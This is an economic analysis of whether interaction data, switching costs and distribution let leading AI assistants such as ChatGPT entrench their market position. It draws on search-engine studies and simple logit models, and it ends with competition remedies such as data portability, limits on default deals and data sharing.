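Whether a technical advance helps the incumbent or the entrant depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. Some products need a minimum amount of data before they improve at all. Hagiu and Wright show that if both firms are still below that minimum, an advance that brings them equally closer to it helps the incumbent, which will reach it first. Once both firms are improving, an advance that brings them closer to the top of the curve helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time left to benefit from its lead. The large AI assistants are surely past the minimum for ordinary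 tasks, so general progress in learning from data should now help challengers on those tasks.

### Free products and customers' expectations

The entrant in the example can win because it can cut its price. If both products have to be free and learning is across users, customers choose whichever product is better today, and the entrant has to be $10 better. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so a data advantage may protect its free service more than its subscriptions. But a challenger can still offer free users higher limits or a more expensive model than the leader does, which has much the same effect as a price cut.

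Under within-user learning, the same condition applies to each customer separately, and N counts how often the firm has served that person. Someone who has never used an assistant has no history with either firm, so the incumbent has no data advantage in competing for them. The winner also earns less than it would from across-user learning, because customers in the model foresee becoming tied to the product and demand a lower price at the start. Real users probably give this little thought when they sign up, and if they ignore it, the firm earns as much as it would from across-user learning.

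Customers' expectations start to matter when a product learns in both ways. A user then wants to be on the product that everyone else will help improve, and loses personal history by choosing the wrong one and moving later. If two free products start with no data and everyone expects the first to win, the second can be sure of winning only if it is better by at least

δ × min(A, W)

where A is what across-user learning adds to the product and W is a weighted average of what within-user learning adds. If A is $10 and W is $4, the favoured product can be almost $3.60 worse and still win. If either A or W is zero, expectations make no difference. A tool that lets people take their history with them works much like a smaller W, so it would also weaken the advantage of being the product that everyone expects to win.

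The model exaggerates how easily a leader can pull away because it assumes that the losing firm serves nobody and learns nothing, and that customers can use only one product at a time. In the real market, Gemini and Claude have hundreds of millions of users, and their developers keep learning from them while trailing ChatGPT. In a later article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright themselves say that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

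### How soon extra data stop helping

In many prediction tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

error = c × D⁻ᵇ

Here D is the amount of data, c is a constant and b measures how quickly the system learns. Ten times as much data cuts the error by about 21% if b is 0.1 and by about 50% if b is 0.3.

ChatGPT has about 1.7 times as many users as Gemini. If data grow in proportion to users, ChatGPT would make 5% fewer errors with a b of 0.1 and 14% fewer with a b of 0.3. But in Graphite's count, ChatGPT has at least eight times as many sessions as any rival. If data grow in proportion to sessions instead, the reductions would be at least 19% and 46%.

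Nobody seems to have published a value of b for a commercial assistant. The *Vela* experiment allows a rough guess for one model, whose score rose from 59.2 to 63 when its developers increased the number of examples from 4,700 to 75,000. If every point short of 100 counts as error, b was only about 0.035, and ten times the data would cut the error by 8%. This estimate comes from a single benchmark.

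A higher b does not always mean a more lasting advantage. Suppose a rival gets 10% of requests wrong and the leader has ten times its data. The gap between their error rates is 2.1 percentage points if b is 0.1 and 5 points if b is 0.3. If both then collect a thousand times as much data, the gap shrinks to 1 point in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Faster learning gives the leader a bigger advantage at first, but the gap then shrinks faster because both firms have fewer errors left to fix.

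### What happens when data go out of date

Meta's reward models became less accurate within months, and prompts from recent users improved its chat characters more than older ones did. If data lose a fraction d of their value each month and a firm collects *a* units a month, its useful stock after m months is

a × (1 − (1 − d)ᵐ) / d

If two firms collect data at the same monthly rate, one for 36 months and the other for 12, the first has three times as much data as the second. But if data lose 10% of their value each month, the first firm's data are worth only 1.36 times as much (9.77 months' worth against 7.18). With a b of 0.3, this decay reduces its advantage from 28% fewer errors to 9% fewer.

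An older firm's advantage in current users does not shrink as its old data becomes less useful. If it also collects ten times as much data each month as a newer rival, it will always have at least ten times as much useful data.

### Evidence from web search

Researchers have studied how data affect quality far more carefully in search engines than in assistants. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, for *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using its full record of past searches and 11 smaller portions of it, down to 0.1%, without changing its algorithm. Human assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

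For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of all searches in the sample, though each one occurred only about once a week. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

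The experiment is good evidence that more data would have improved Cliqz's results. It probably understates the effect, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on smaller amounts of data. But it can't show whether Google's data would have been enough for Cliqz to match Google, since Google's algorithm may also handle rare queries better.

Klein and colleagues also point to Bing. Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to it in 2023, yet Google kept about 90% of the world search market, which they take as a sign that a better algorithm is not enough. The case is weak evidence about data, though, because Allcott and colleagues found that people hardly respond to moderate changes in the quality of search results.

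In *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He, Kannan and colleagues used browser records of more than 500 billion searches on two large search engines. Popular queries had much higher click-through rates, the researchers' measure of whether the results met the user's need. But a popular query, such as the name of a bank, may be easy to answer. The researchers therefore followed about 18,000 queries that were new or rare and later became moderately popular. Their click-through rate rose by about two percentage points, from around 70%, over their first 1,000 clicks. The difference between popular and rare queries was about ten times as large, so most of it probably arose because rare queries are harder to answer.

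Two points may be more than it sounds. If a new search engine could reach 60% without any data of its own, it would trail the leaders by only ten points, and two points would be a fifth of that gap. He and his colleagues still conclude that a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh the larger firm's advantage. Five of the six worked at Microsoft, which had reason to emphasise scale in its competition with Google.

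They also found that data about one query help with others. The first time somebody searched for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", both engines gave excellent results because they already had data on each part of the phrase. Automatic grouping reduced 1.1 billion apparently different queries to about 118 million distinct intentions.

The length of each user's history matters too. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses records from Yahoo to study whether knowing more about individual users helps a search engine learn from all of them. An early draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), covers about 80 million searches from July 2010 and measures quality by how often a search ended with a click on the top result. For queries that started at 25%, 10,000 searches raised quality by about 8 percentage points when the users had long histories and by 4.8 when they had short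 ones. If assistants learn in the same way, data from ChatGPT's frequent users are worth more to OpenAI than the same amount of data from occasional users. But histories were not assigned at random, so the difference may also reflect frequent users searching for things that are easier to improve.

### From search engines to assistants

Language models should need less data for each rare request than search engines do. Cliqz had to learn which page to show for each query, or at least for each group of similar queries. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before its first conversation. If users teach it to handle empty cells in a florist's spreadsheet, it can probably handle them in a plumber's too. The sharing of data between related queries that He and colleagues found is likely to be much stronger in assistants.

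Data from assistants is also harder to use than search data. Few conversations contain a signal as clear as a click on a search result. Requests are longer and more varied than search queries, so exact repeats are rarer. A company may therefore learn less from extra conversations than from extra searches, which would reduce the leader's advantage but also make it harder for a small rival to learn.

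The split between popular and rare queries probably carries over to AI assistants. Any large assistant has already received so many requests to shorten emails that a billion more will hardly help. The leader's extra data should matter most for unusual tasks, where its rivals have only a few examples.

### What a rival can use instead

A company with few users can get training data in several other ways.

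| Substitute | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Judging which of two answers is better | What people will ask for next |
| Automatically checked tasks | Programming and mathematics | Tasks without a clear right answer |
| Synthetic data | Practice on familiar kinds of request | Needs that nobody thought to simulate |
| Public chat datasets | Common requests | Recent and confidential ones |
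| A rival's outputs | Copying what the rival's model already does well | How users reacted, and anything unreleased |

Annotators may be the closest substitute for users' reactions. Meta relied on them for its main reward model even though it had plenty of real users. At $5 per careful comparison, a million would cost $5 million, which any serious competitor can afford. If each comparison takes an hour of a surgeon's time at $200, a million would cost $200 million. But specialists can spot mistakes that a patient asking the same question would miss.

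Automatic checks cost even less, because software can test millions of answers without anyone reading them. It can run tests on a program or compare a mathematical answer with the known one, where one exists. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) points out that companies such as OpenAI improved their models' reasoning largely with public datasets, including the GSM8K collection of maths problems. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics could therefore have happened without a large user base. By comparison, Cursor's live training on users' reactions produced gains of only 2 to 3%.

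Synthetic data are examples that a model or other software generates. Manne and Auer cite research suggesting that such data can replace real data and sometimes work better. This is plausible for tasks that developers already understand, because they can generate as many variations as they like. But synthetic requests will not show developers that thousands of people have started asking about a tax rule that changed last week.

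The public WildChat collection holds about as many conversations as ChatGPT now has sessions in a minute. It may still be large enough for common tasks, since Tencent's main training set for CodeBuddy had only 50,000 examples. Age is a bigger problem, because if data lose 10% of their value each month, a two-year-old collection is worth only 8% of what it was.

A company can also send a rival's model a large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which researchers call distillation. If user data improved the rival's answers, the imitator gets some of that improvement without having the users. AI companies' terms of use generally forbid this, and the imitator still has to know which questions to ask.

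Search engines offer some evidence of how much a company gains from using a rival's outputs. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) studied a Chinese technology company that used a leading search engine's suggestions in its own search box. In a 108-day experiment on more than two million users, the company removed this access for a randomly chosen group. Their clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%, so the leader's data were useful, but the company kept most of the clicks without them. Cliqz learned from its rivals through its browser software, which recorded what people searched for and clicked on in any search engine, including Google. Its success with popular queries may therefore be partly due to Google's own ranking.

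None of these substitutes replaces the live experiments that a large user base makes possible.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best one sets a minimum for what a new competitor can offer. In Hagiu and Wright's model, access to it raises s for every entrant. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, which uses its own index of model capabilities, had earlier estimated an average gap of three months. Its newer estimate is four months for the period since January 2026.

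*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

A gap of a few months is good evidence that a developer can build a very capable model without ChatGPT's user base. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives an early example. In December 2024, before most people had heard of its assistant, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that scored 94.1 on a combined measure, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. Chips, staff and money also affect the gap, so user data can account for only part of it.

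This evidence has two weaknesses. First, benchmarks mostly test tasks whose answers software can check, and developers need user data least for those tasks. An open-weight model could be three months behind on mathematics and much further behind at asking questions when it should or giving answers of the right length. Second, some open-weight developers may have trained on closed models' outputs. If so, the gap partly measures how quickly they can copy the leaders, and it could widen if the leaders found a way to stop them.

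A rival that stays three months behind never catches up. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead in one technical area by training directly on users' feedback. But if an open model can already do a customer's task well, that customer has little reason to pay for the newest closed one.

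### Manne and Auer's sceptical case

Manne and Auer argue that competition authorities have greatly exaggerated the importance of data. When ChatGPT appeared, Google had years of searches and Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats. OpenAI had neither, yet it built the first very successful assistant. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, while Google's Bard (now Gemini) had 19.5 million. Google had overtaken Yahoo with far fewer users and less data. Manne and Auer conclude that a firm needs enough data, not the most, and that once it has enough, engineering decisions matter more.

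They also object to calling data a barrier to entry at all, because companies use data to make their products better or cheaper, and any improvement makes it harder for rivals to compete. They argue that if authorities treated this as a problem, they would be asking firms to compete less. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) goes further and warns that early antitrust action over data could harm innovation and competition.

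The ChatGPT example is less convincing now than it was in 2023. It shows that data from search engines and social networks did not decide who led in AI assistants. But Manne and Auer say that the most useful data come from the market a company is trying to enter. A new travel business, for instance, would learn more from a travel site's records than from Google's. By the same reasoning, the most useful data for an assistant are conversations with assistants, and OpenAI now has more of those than anyone else.

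*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) makes a related distinction between owning a collection of data and controlling where future data will come from. If old conversations lose their value quickly, controlling the source matters much more, because a rival that bought or imitated a collection still couldn't buy next month's ChatGPT conversations.

Gemini's growth is better support for the sceptics. In April 2023 Bard, as Gemini was then called, had less than a tenth of ChatGPT's visitors, and by May 2026 Gemini had 60% as many users. It caught up this far despite starting with far fewer conversations, but Google could promote it through its own products, so its growth doesn't show that data are unimportant. Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users in May 2026, yet in Zou's survey nearly as many people used it as their primary platform for coding.

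### Rare tasks and private workflows

The best reply to the sceptics is that even a large rival seldom sees some tasks. ChatGPT has about 61 billion sessions a month, and its rivals in Graphite's count have fewer than 7.6 billion each. A task that comes up once in a billion sessions therefore gives OpenAI about 61 examples a month and a rival seven at most. If a model needs 50 useful examples to learn the task, OpenAI has enough in the first month. A rival that collects seven a month needs about a year if its data lose 10% of their value each month.

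A rival that collects only four examples a month will never have enough, because its useful stock can't grow beyond 40. Decay therefore reduces the advantage a leader gets from old data, but it can also stop smaller rivals from ever learning rare tasks.

How much this matters depends on how similar rare tasks are to each other. If the model can learn the same thing from any of ten related tasks, a rival that gets four examples of each per month has 40 a month and needs only two months to collect enough. A company can also hire a few specialists to write 50 examples if it knows the task exists, so part of the leader's advantage is discovering such tasks sooner.

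Private workflows are harder to imitate. An insurer may have its own way of handling disputed claims that isn't in any public dataset or known to outside annotators. An AI company whose assistant is used by many insurers could learn what their methods have in common. But AI companies commonly promise not to train on business customers' data. The assistant may then learn how one insurer works without improving for the others, in which case a rival competing for a new insurer is at no disadvantage.

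Where customers do allow training on their data, the advantage goes to the company that handles most of a given kind of work, even if another has more users. Tencent used data from its own programmers, about 10,000 of whom used CodeBuddy each day, to improve the tool's suggestions for outside users. A specialist company that serves most insurers could learn more about disputed claims than the maker of a general assistant with a billion users.

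## Combining the estimates: when a lead becomes permanent

Switching costs help a company keep its users, and interaction data may help it win new ones. A small model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for ChatGPT or any other product.

### Two products and a choice every period

Suppose a leader has a share s of all users and a single rival has the rest. Both charge the same price, and every user chooses again each period, whereas users in the urn models never reconsidered. A user of the leader stays with probability

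1 / (1 + exp(−c − q))

and a user of the rival moves to the leader with probability

1 / (1 + exp(c − q))

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Economists call these logit probabilities. The switching cost is c and the leader's advantage in quality is q, both relative to how much users' tastes vary. The advantage comes from the leader's extra data:

q = g × (2s − 1)

The term in brackets is the lead, which is the leader's share minus the rival's, and g is the strength of the feedback from market share to quality. A leader with 80% of users has a lead of 0.6 and a quality advantage of 0.6g.

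If the products are equally good, a user stays with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c)). That is 50% when c is 0, 88% when c is 2 and 98% when c is 4.

### Switching costs alone only delay the end of a lead

Without feedback from data (g = 0), both products lose the same fraction of their users each period. At c = 2 that fraction is 12%, so a leader with 80% of the market loses 9.5 points and wins back 2.4, which leaves it with 73%. In general, the lead shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 each period, and half of it is gone after

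ln(0.5) / ln(2p − 1)

periods. That is about 2.5 periods at c = 2 and 19 at c = 4. However high the switching cost, the lead fades in the end, because the larger product always has more users to lose.

Whether 19 periods is a long time depends on how often people reconsider which platform to use. Half the lead is gone in about a year and a half if they reconsider every month, but it takes 19 years if they do so once a year.

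### When feedback makes a lead last

Call the lead d. Because the leader has more users to lose, it loses (1 − p) × d more of the market than it gains each period. Feedback works the other way. When the lead is small, a quality advantage of gd raises each user's chance of choosing the leader by about p(1 − p) × gd. Adding the two effects gives the change in the leader's share:

(1 − p) × d × (pg − 1)

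The lead therefore grows if g is greater than 1/p and fades if it is smaller.

This calculation holds only near an even split, but the threshold is exact. Shares stop moving when arrivals equal departures, which requires

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(1 + exp(c + q)) − ln(1 + exp(c − q))

As the lead grows, the left side rises more than proportionally, while the right side rises at most proportionally. The two sides can therefore be equal at a point other than 50% only if the right side is steeper at 50%, which again requires g to be greater than 1/p.

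| Switching cost c | Time for half the lead to fade, g = 0 | The same for a small lead, g = 1 | g needed for a lasting lead | Leader's final share, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gone after 1 period | 1 period | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 periods | 24 periods | 1.14 | 87% |
| 4 | 19 periods | about 1,070 periods | 1.02 | 92% |

Switching costs make a lead last longer, and feedback can make it permanent. Each also strengthens the other's effect. At a switching cost of c = 2, feedback too weak to make a lead permanent still makes a small one last nearly ten times as long. At a feedback strength of g = 1.5, the market evens out if switching is free, but the leader keeps 87% of it if the switching cost is 2.

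The threshold falls because switching costs reduce the leader's loss of users more than they reduce the effect of its better product on users' choices. When c rises from 0 to 2, the share of users who leave an equally good product falls by 76%, while the effect of a small quality gap falls by only 58%. But switching costs also slow the leader's gains. At g = 1.5, a small lead doubles in about 9 periods if c is 2 and in about 41 if c is 4.

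### How a better rival breaks in

A rival can overcome the switching cost, c, with a large enough jump in quality. If its lead equals c after subtracting the leader's data advantage, each of the leader's users has an even chance of leaving, so the rival wins half of the leader's remaining users every period for as long as it keeps that lead. At c = 2, a leader with 80% of the market would have about 40% after one period and 21% after two.

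Feedback increases the jump in quality that the rival needs. In the market where the leader holds 87%, its data are worth 1.12, so the rival's product has to be 3.12 better before data are counted. But once the leader drops to 44%, the rival has more data than the leader. Even if the leader matches the jump in the next period, the rival keeps gaining until it holds 87% of the market.

A small quality advantage can also be enough to overtake the leader if it lasts. In the same market, a rival that is permanently better by 0.2, a tenth of the switching cost, catches up after about 38 periods and then pulls ahead. Any permanent advantage above about 0.12 eventually has the same result. The "permanent" lead in the table is therefore permanent only against a rival that is no better. A leader that charges more than its rival runs the same risk, because users treat a higher price like lower quality.

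The model probably understates this danger because its users compare the switching cost with the benefit from a single period. But it assumes that everyone makes this comparison, and about a third of people in the Bing experiment never did.

### New users and people who use both products

The model also leaves out people who have never used either product. Suppose they make up a tenth of all users each period and choose without any switching cost. With no feedback and c at 4, half the lead then fades in about 5 periods instead of 19.

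New users also change the feedback needed for a lasting lead, in a way the simpler model doesn't predict. The threshold falls from 2 when c is 0 to 1.32 when c is 2, then rises to 1.62 when c is 4. When switching costs are very high, existing users of both products stay where they are, so newcomers decide where the shares end up, and newcomers have no habit for the feedback to build on. The slowdown in the market's growth during 2026 is therefore important, because weaker feedback is enough to entrench a leader as newcomers become rarer.

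Multi-homing weakens both switching costs and feedback. If 40% of users gave both companies equal amounts of data, the gap in data would shrink by 40%, and a g of 1.5 would act like 0.9, which is too weak to sustain a lead at any switching cost. The real reduction is probably smaller, because most people who use several assistants rely mainly on one.

### How strong the feedback might be

Nobody has measured g for AI assistants, but blind comparisons of models give a rough idea. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports scores from LMSYS, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. The leaderboard uses the same logit curve as the model above, so this corresponds to a quality gap of 0.21. If ChatGPT then had 85% of the combined users of ChatGPT and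 Google's assistant, and the entire quality gap came from user data, g would be only about 0.3.

That estimate could be too low. A user who compares many answers over several months may notice a gap that is hard to see in a single answer. If people gave the gap four times as much weight, g would be 1.2, enough for a lasting lead at c = 2. Google may also have used its computing power to offset a real disadvantage in data.

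Newcomers' choices suggest stronger feedback. ChatGPT won about three quarters of the growth in daily app users that Cohen and colleagues measured up to the end of 2025. If that growth came entirely from new users without habits, they chose as if ChatGPT were ahead by ln 3, or 1.1. Dividing this by ChatGPT's average lead over its rivals combined gives a g of about 1.6. But the figure comes from net totals, and much of ChatGPT's appeal to newcomers was probably its fame, which counts as feedback only if it grows with the number of users, not if it is left over from being first.

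In the model, g should include every advantage that grows with market share, not only data. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop between revenue and computing power, similar to OpenAI's "flywheel". The strength of that loop, however, would depend on a platform's share of sales rather than its share of users.

ChatGPT's falling share since 2023 is some evidence against a high g. It does not rule one out, because rivals' models also improved a great deal in those years.

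### Distribution through existing products

A company can also win users by placing an assistant in products that people already have. This advantage, called distribution, does not depend on the assistant's market share, so it belongs in the model as a fixed bonus for one side. With no feedback and c at 2, a bonus of 0.5 gives that side a lasting 71% of the market, so a stable unequal split does not prove that a lead reinforces itself.

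Google has the most to gain from distribution. *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gemini has become Google's 14th product with a billion users, joining others such as Search, Gmail, Android, Chrome and YouTube. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to over a billion a year later, a rise of 54%. Growth had slowed to about 5% in the last three months. These are Google's own counts, which are well above Sensor Tower's.

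Distribution alone can't explain the timing of Gemini's growth. Android, Chrome and Search already had billions of users in October 2024, when Gemini had only 90 million. *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (9to5Google, 2025) takes the Gemini figure from court documents. Google must have promoted Gemini harder after October 2024, or improved it enough that people who came across it kept using it.

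Google released an image model called Nano Banana in August 2025, and Cohen and colleagues found that Gemini's downloads rose 373% around the launch. In September Google credited the model with 23 million new users. That is about 8% of the 300 million users Gemini gained between March and October, so most of the growth needs another explanation.

At least some of Gemini's new users also do more than open it once by accident. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose its panel size or margin of error.

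Comparing Gemini's share on Android phones and iPhones would help separate the effect of distribution from that of learning from user data. Whatever Google learns from conversations improves Gemini on every phone, but Google controls the software only on Android. If Gemini's share were much higher among Android users than among similar iPhone users in the same country, data could not explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues found that 87.4% of Gemini's app users were on Android, compared with 62.5% of Claude's. However, Gemini is also popular in countries such as India where most phones run Android, so these figures do not isolate the effect of Google's control over Android.

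Google created another test on October 9, 2026, when it removed the two stronger Gemini models from free accounts and left only Flash-Lite. If free users keep using the app as much as before, distribution or habit probably keeps them there more than the quality of the answers does.

Distribution can outweigh a large lead in web search, judging by Allcott and colleagues' prediction of what would happen if Bing were the default in every browser. But they also predicted that users would be much worse off, so a shift in market share after a change of default does not mean that people prefer the new product.

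Meta's agent, Muse, could provide a cleaner test than Gemini. Few people have long-standing habits with any personal agent yet, and Meta can offer Muse to people who already use WhatsApp and Instagram. If Muse spreads much faster among those users than among similar people who use neither app, distribution is the likely cause. The comparison should count people who trust Muse with regular tasks, because sign-ups alone would be weak evidence.

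### The forecast of lasting concentration

Korinek and Vipra make the fullest case that a few firms could come to dominate. They compare AI companies with the early internet platforms, many of which also competed fiercely and lost money for years. Most of those platforms failed, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI because the cost of building a leading model keeps rising, so a market of a given size can support fewer companies. They acknowledge that the market is growing too, and that it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

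In the model's terms, they expect a high c, since they argue that inertia makes users "vastly more difficult" to win from a dominant firm. They are less confident about g. They consider feedback from user data real but not the main source of better quality. The model omits rising costs because it is built on the assumption that a rival exists. If the rival runs out of money, the leader keeps the market even when g is zero.

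Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that needs no users. A laboratory with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead in quality would keep growing. This would favour the company with the best model, which may not be the one with the most popular assistant. If this were happening, the gap between the leading developers and the rest should be widening, but the best open-weight models have stayed only months behind.

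Korinek and Vipra's own account of the market is a reason for caution about such forecasts. When they wrote their first draft, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete. Although OpenAI had lost its lead in quality, it still had far more users and revenue than its rivals.

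### The case for continued rivalry

Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, are more doubtful that feedback stays strong, though they also expect a handful of firms to dominate general-purpose models. They expect large companies to pull ahead early and smaller ones to reach similar quality later, because data have diminishing returns. In the model, this means g starts high and falls.

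A lead could still last a long time after that. Suppose c is 4 and the leader has reached 92% with a g of 1.5, and then g drops to 0.5. Its lead would take about 35 periods to halve, although neither company's data would be worth much more than the other's by then. Schrepel and Pentland similarly say that a dominant firm's position may no longer reflect a better model, and they name inertia as one of the things to watch.

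Schrepel and Pentland expect much stronger competition in models adapted to a single person or organisation, where g would be small. But within-user learning also raises c, so they may be too optimistic about this part of the market.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, question g more directly. They think it is "probably too early" to say that learning from users will favour the largest firms. But they still predict a concentrated market, because established companies control what a new developer needs, such as computing power, private data and ways to reach users. For example, the owner of a browser or messaging app can make its own AI model the default. In the model, these advantages are a fixed bonus that would remain even if g were zero.

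Their forecast is more about the number of firms than about which firm leads. They allow that the most important of these assets may not exist yet, in which case companies not yet founded could end up in control. They also describe one way rivalry could survive, in which a large technology company gives its models away to weaken its competitors.

Meta did this for a time with its Llama models. By the end of 2023, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Free models can improve a challenger's product but not its distribution. Azoulay and colleagues note that Llama did not stop the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from spreading.

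Open models have also earned little for their developers. Mozilla, which supports open models, estimates that they do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue, according to Tech Policy Press. Open models can limit what a leader charges, because customers can switch to them. But if revenue is the main source of feedback, most of it still goes to the companies that sell closed models.

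## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Governments can weaken a lasting lead in several ways, each of which addresses a different cause. If OpenAI had to share its training data, a user with two years of stored conversations would still lose them by leaving. If that user could move everything to a rival, the rival's assistant might still be harder to find on a phone that comes with Gemini.

| Cause of the lead | Remedy | What changes hands | Who gets it | How often | How to measure success |
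|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost history | Portability | Conversations, saved facts, inferred profile | The user, or a company the user names | On request, or continuously | Quality of the new assistant's answers in the first week |
| Defaults | Choice screens, limits on exclusive deals | A place on the phone or in the browser | Rival assistants | When a phone is new or a contract ends | What people still use six months later |
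| Across-user learning | Data sharing | Anonymised requests and reactions | Rivals that pass an audit | Often, because old data lose value | Rivals' answers to rare requests |
| Connected accounts and agents | Interoperability | Permission to read data and act in apps | Any agent the user authorises | All the time | Tasks a rival agent can complete |

Most of the rules courts and regulators have adopted concern Google's position in web search. They show how such remedies work in practice, but few would make ChatGPT easier to leave.

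### Portability for lost history

Europeans already have a legal right to data portability. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format. The company must send the data directly to a rival if that is technically feasible, and it normally has a month to respond. European privacy regulators count records of a person's activity as data the person provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. A ChatGPT user can therefore demand old conversations but probably not the profile ChatGPT has inferred from them, which is the hardest part of the user's history to move.

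The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, goes further. Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and any company those users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. Continuous access would suit people who use two assistants, because each could keep up with what they tell the other. But the rule covers an assistant only if the European Commission designates it, as it has done with Google Search.

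In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), in force since June, requires Google to give other companies free tools to obtain people's search data with their permission. Someone could let Claude read ten years of their Google searches, which would reduce the head start Gemini gets from Google's records. The rule doesn't help anyone leave ChatGPT, and the CMA left the Gemini assistant out of the 2025 designation.

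A regulator could test these rules by requiring the experiment that compares answers given with a full history, an exported history and no history. If the exported history improves answers only half as much as the full history does, the export is missing something important. Counting exports would be a poor test, since many people may download a file and never use it.

### Limits on defaults and exclusive deals

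In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive agreements with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains the final judgment of December 5, 2025, which lasts six years.

AI assistants became a serious threat to search engines while the case was under way, and the court wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI assistants. The judgment therefore covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. It covers Gemini, but not the AI features in Google Photos.

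Google had asked for looser rules on its AI products so that it could license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distribute Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in assistants. The court refused because Google had used the same method to protect its search engine. According to the US Department of Justice, the judgment also requires Google to let its partners distribute rival search engines, browsers and AI products.

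Contracts that make Search or Gemini the default must now end after one year. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave every year. The court preferred a fixed end date because Google's partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, and because rivals would know when to bid. Google also can't make payment for one default depend on the partner accepting another. Apple could keep Google as the default search engine in Safari, offer another company's assistant through Siri, and still collect Google's payment for Safari.

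Google may still pay to be the default. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court allowed this because, without the payments, phone prices might rise and small browser developers might struggle to compete. But a yearly contest for the default helps only rivals that can afford to win it. If Google earns $20 a year from each user of a phone and a rival earns $5, Google can outbid the rival every year, even without exclusive terms.

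The court also declined to order choice screens, which ask people to pick a product instead of accepting a default. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe, and called this the consensus of the empirical research. According to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp analysis found that the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90% of the search market. Those findings are compatible because Google has also paid to be Firefox's default search engine.

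The Bing experiment suggests that choice screens achieve so little because they ask people to choose without giving them any experience of the alternative. The screens might work better for assistants, since so many people have already tried more than one. Phone makers could test this by showing a choice screen on a random half of their new phones and checking six months later which assistant people in each half used.

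The CMA proposed choice screens for Android and Chrome in January 2026. By June, according to the law firm Steptoe, it had imposed three other requirements, which cover portability, fair ranking and publishers' control over how Google's AI features use their content.

### Sharing interaction data

The American court ordered data sharing because Google's exclusive deals had brought it more searches, which improved its results and attracted still more users. Google must give some of its data to "qualified competitors", which have to meet security standards, accept audits, pose no national security risk and show that they plan to invest and compete. They must show this again every year, because Google warned that a company could drop its plans and misuse the data. The court named OpenAI among the companies that would easily qualify.

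In Europe, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised search data since March 2024, but Google's first offer attracted only one licensee, which took a small sample. According to PPC Land's account of the Commission's decision, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months, which removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries. The data were also 4.5 months old on average, and a full quarter of data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

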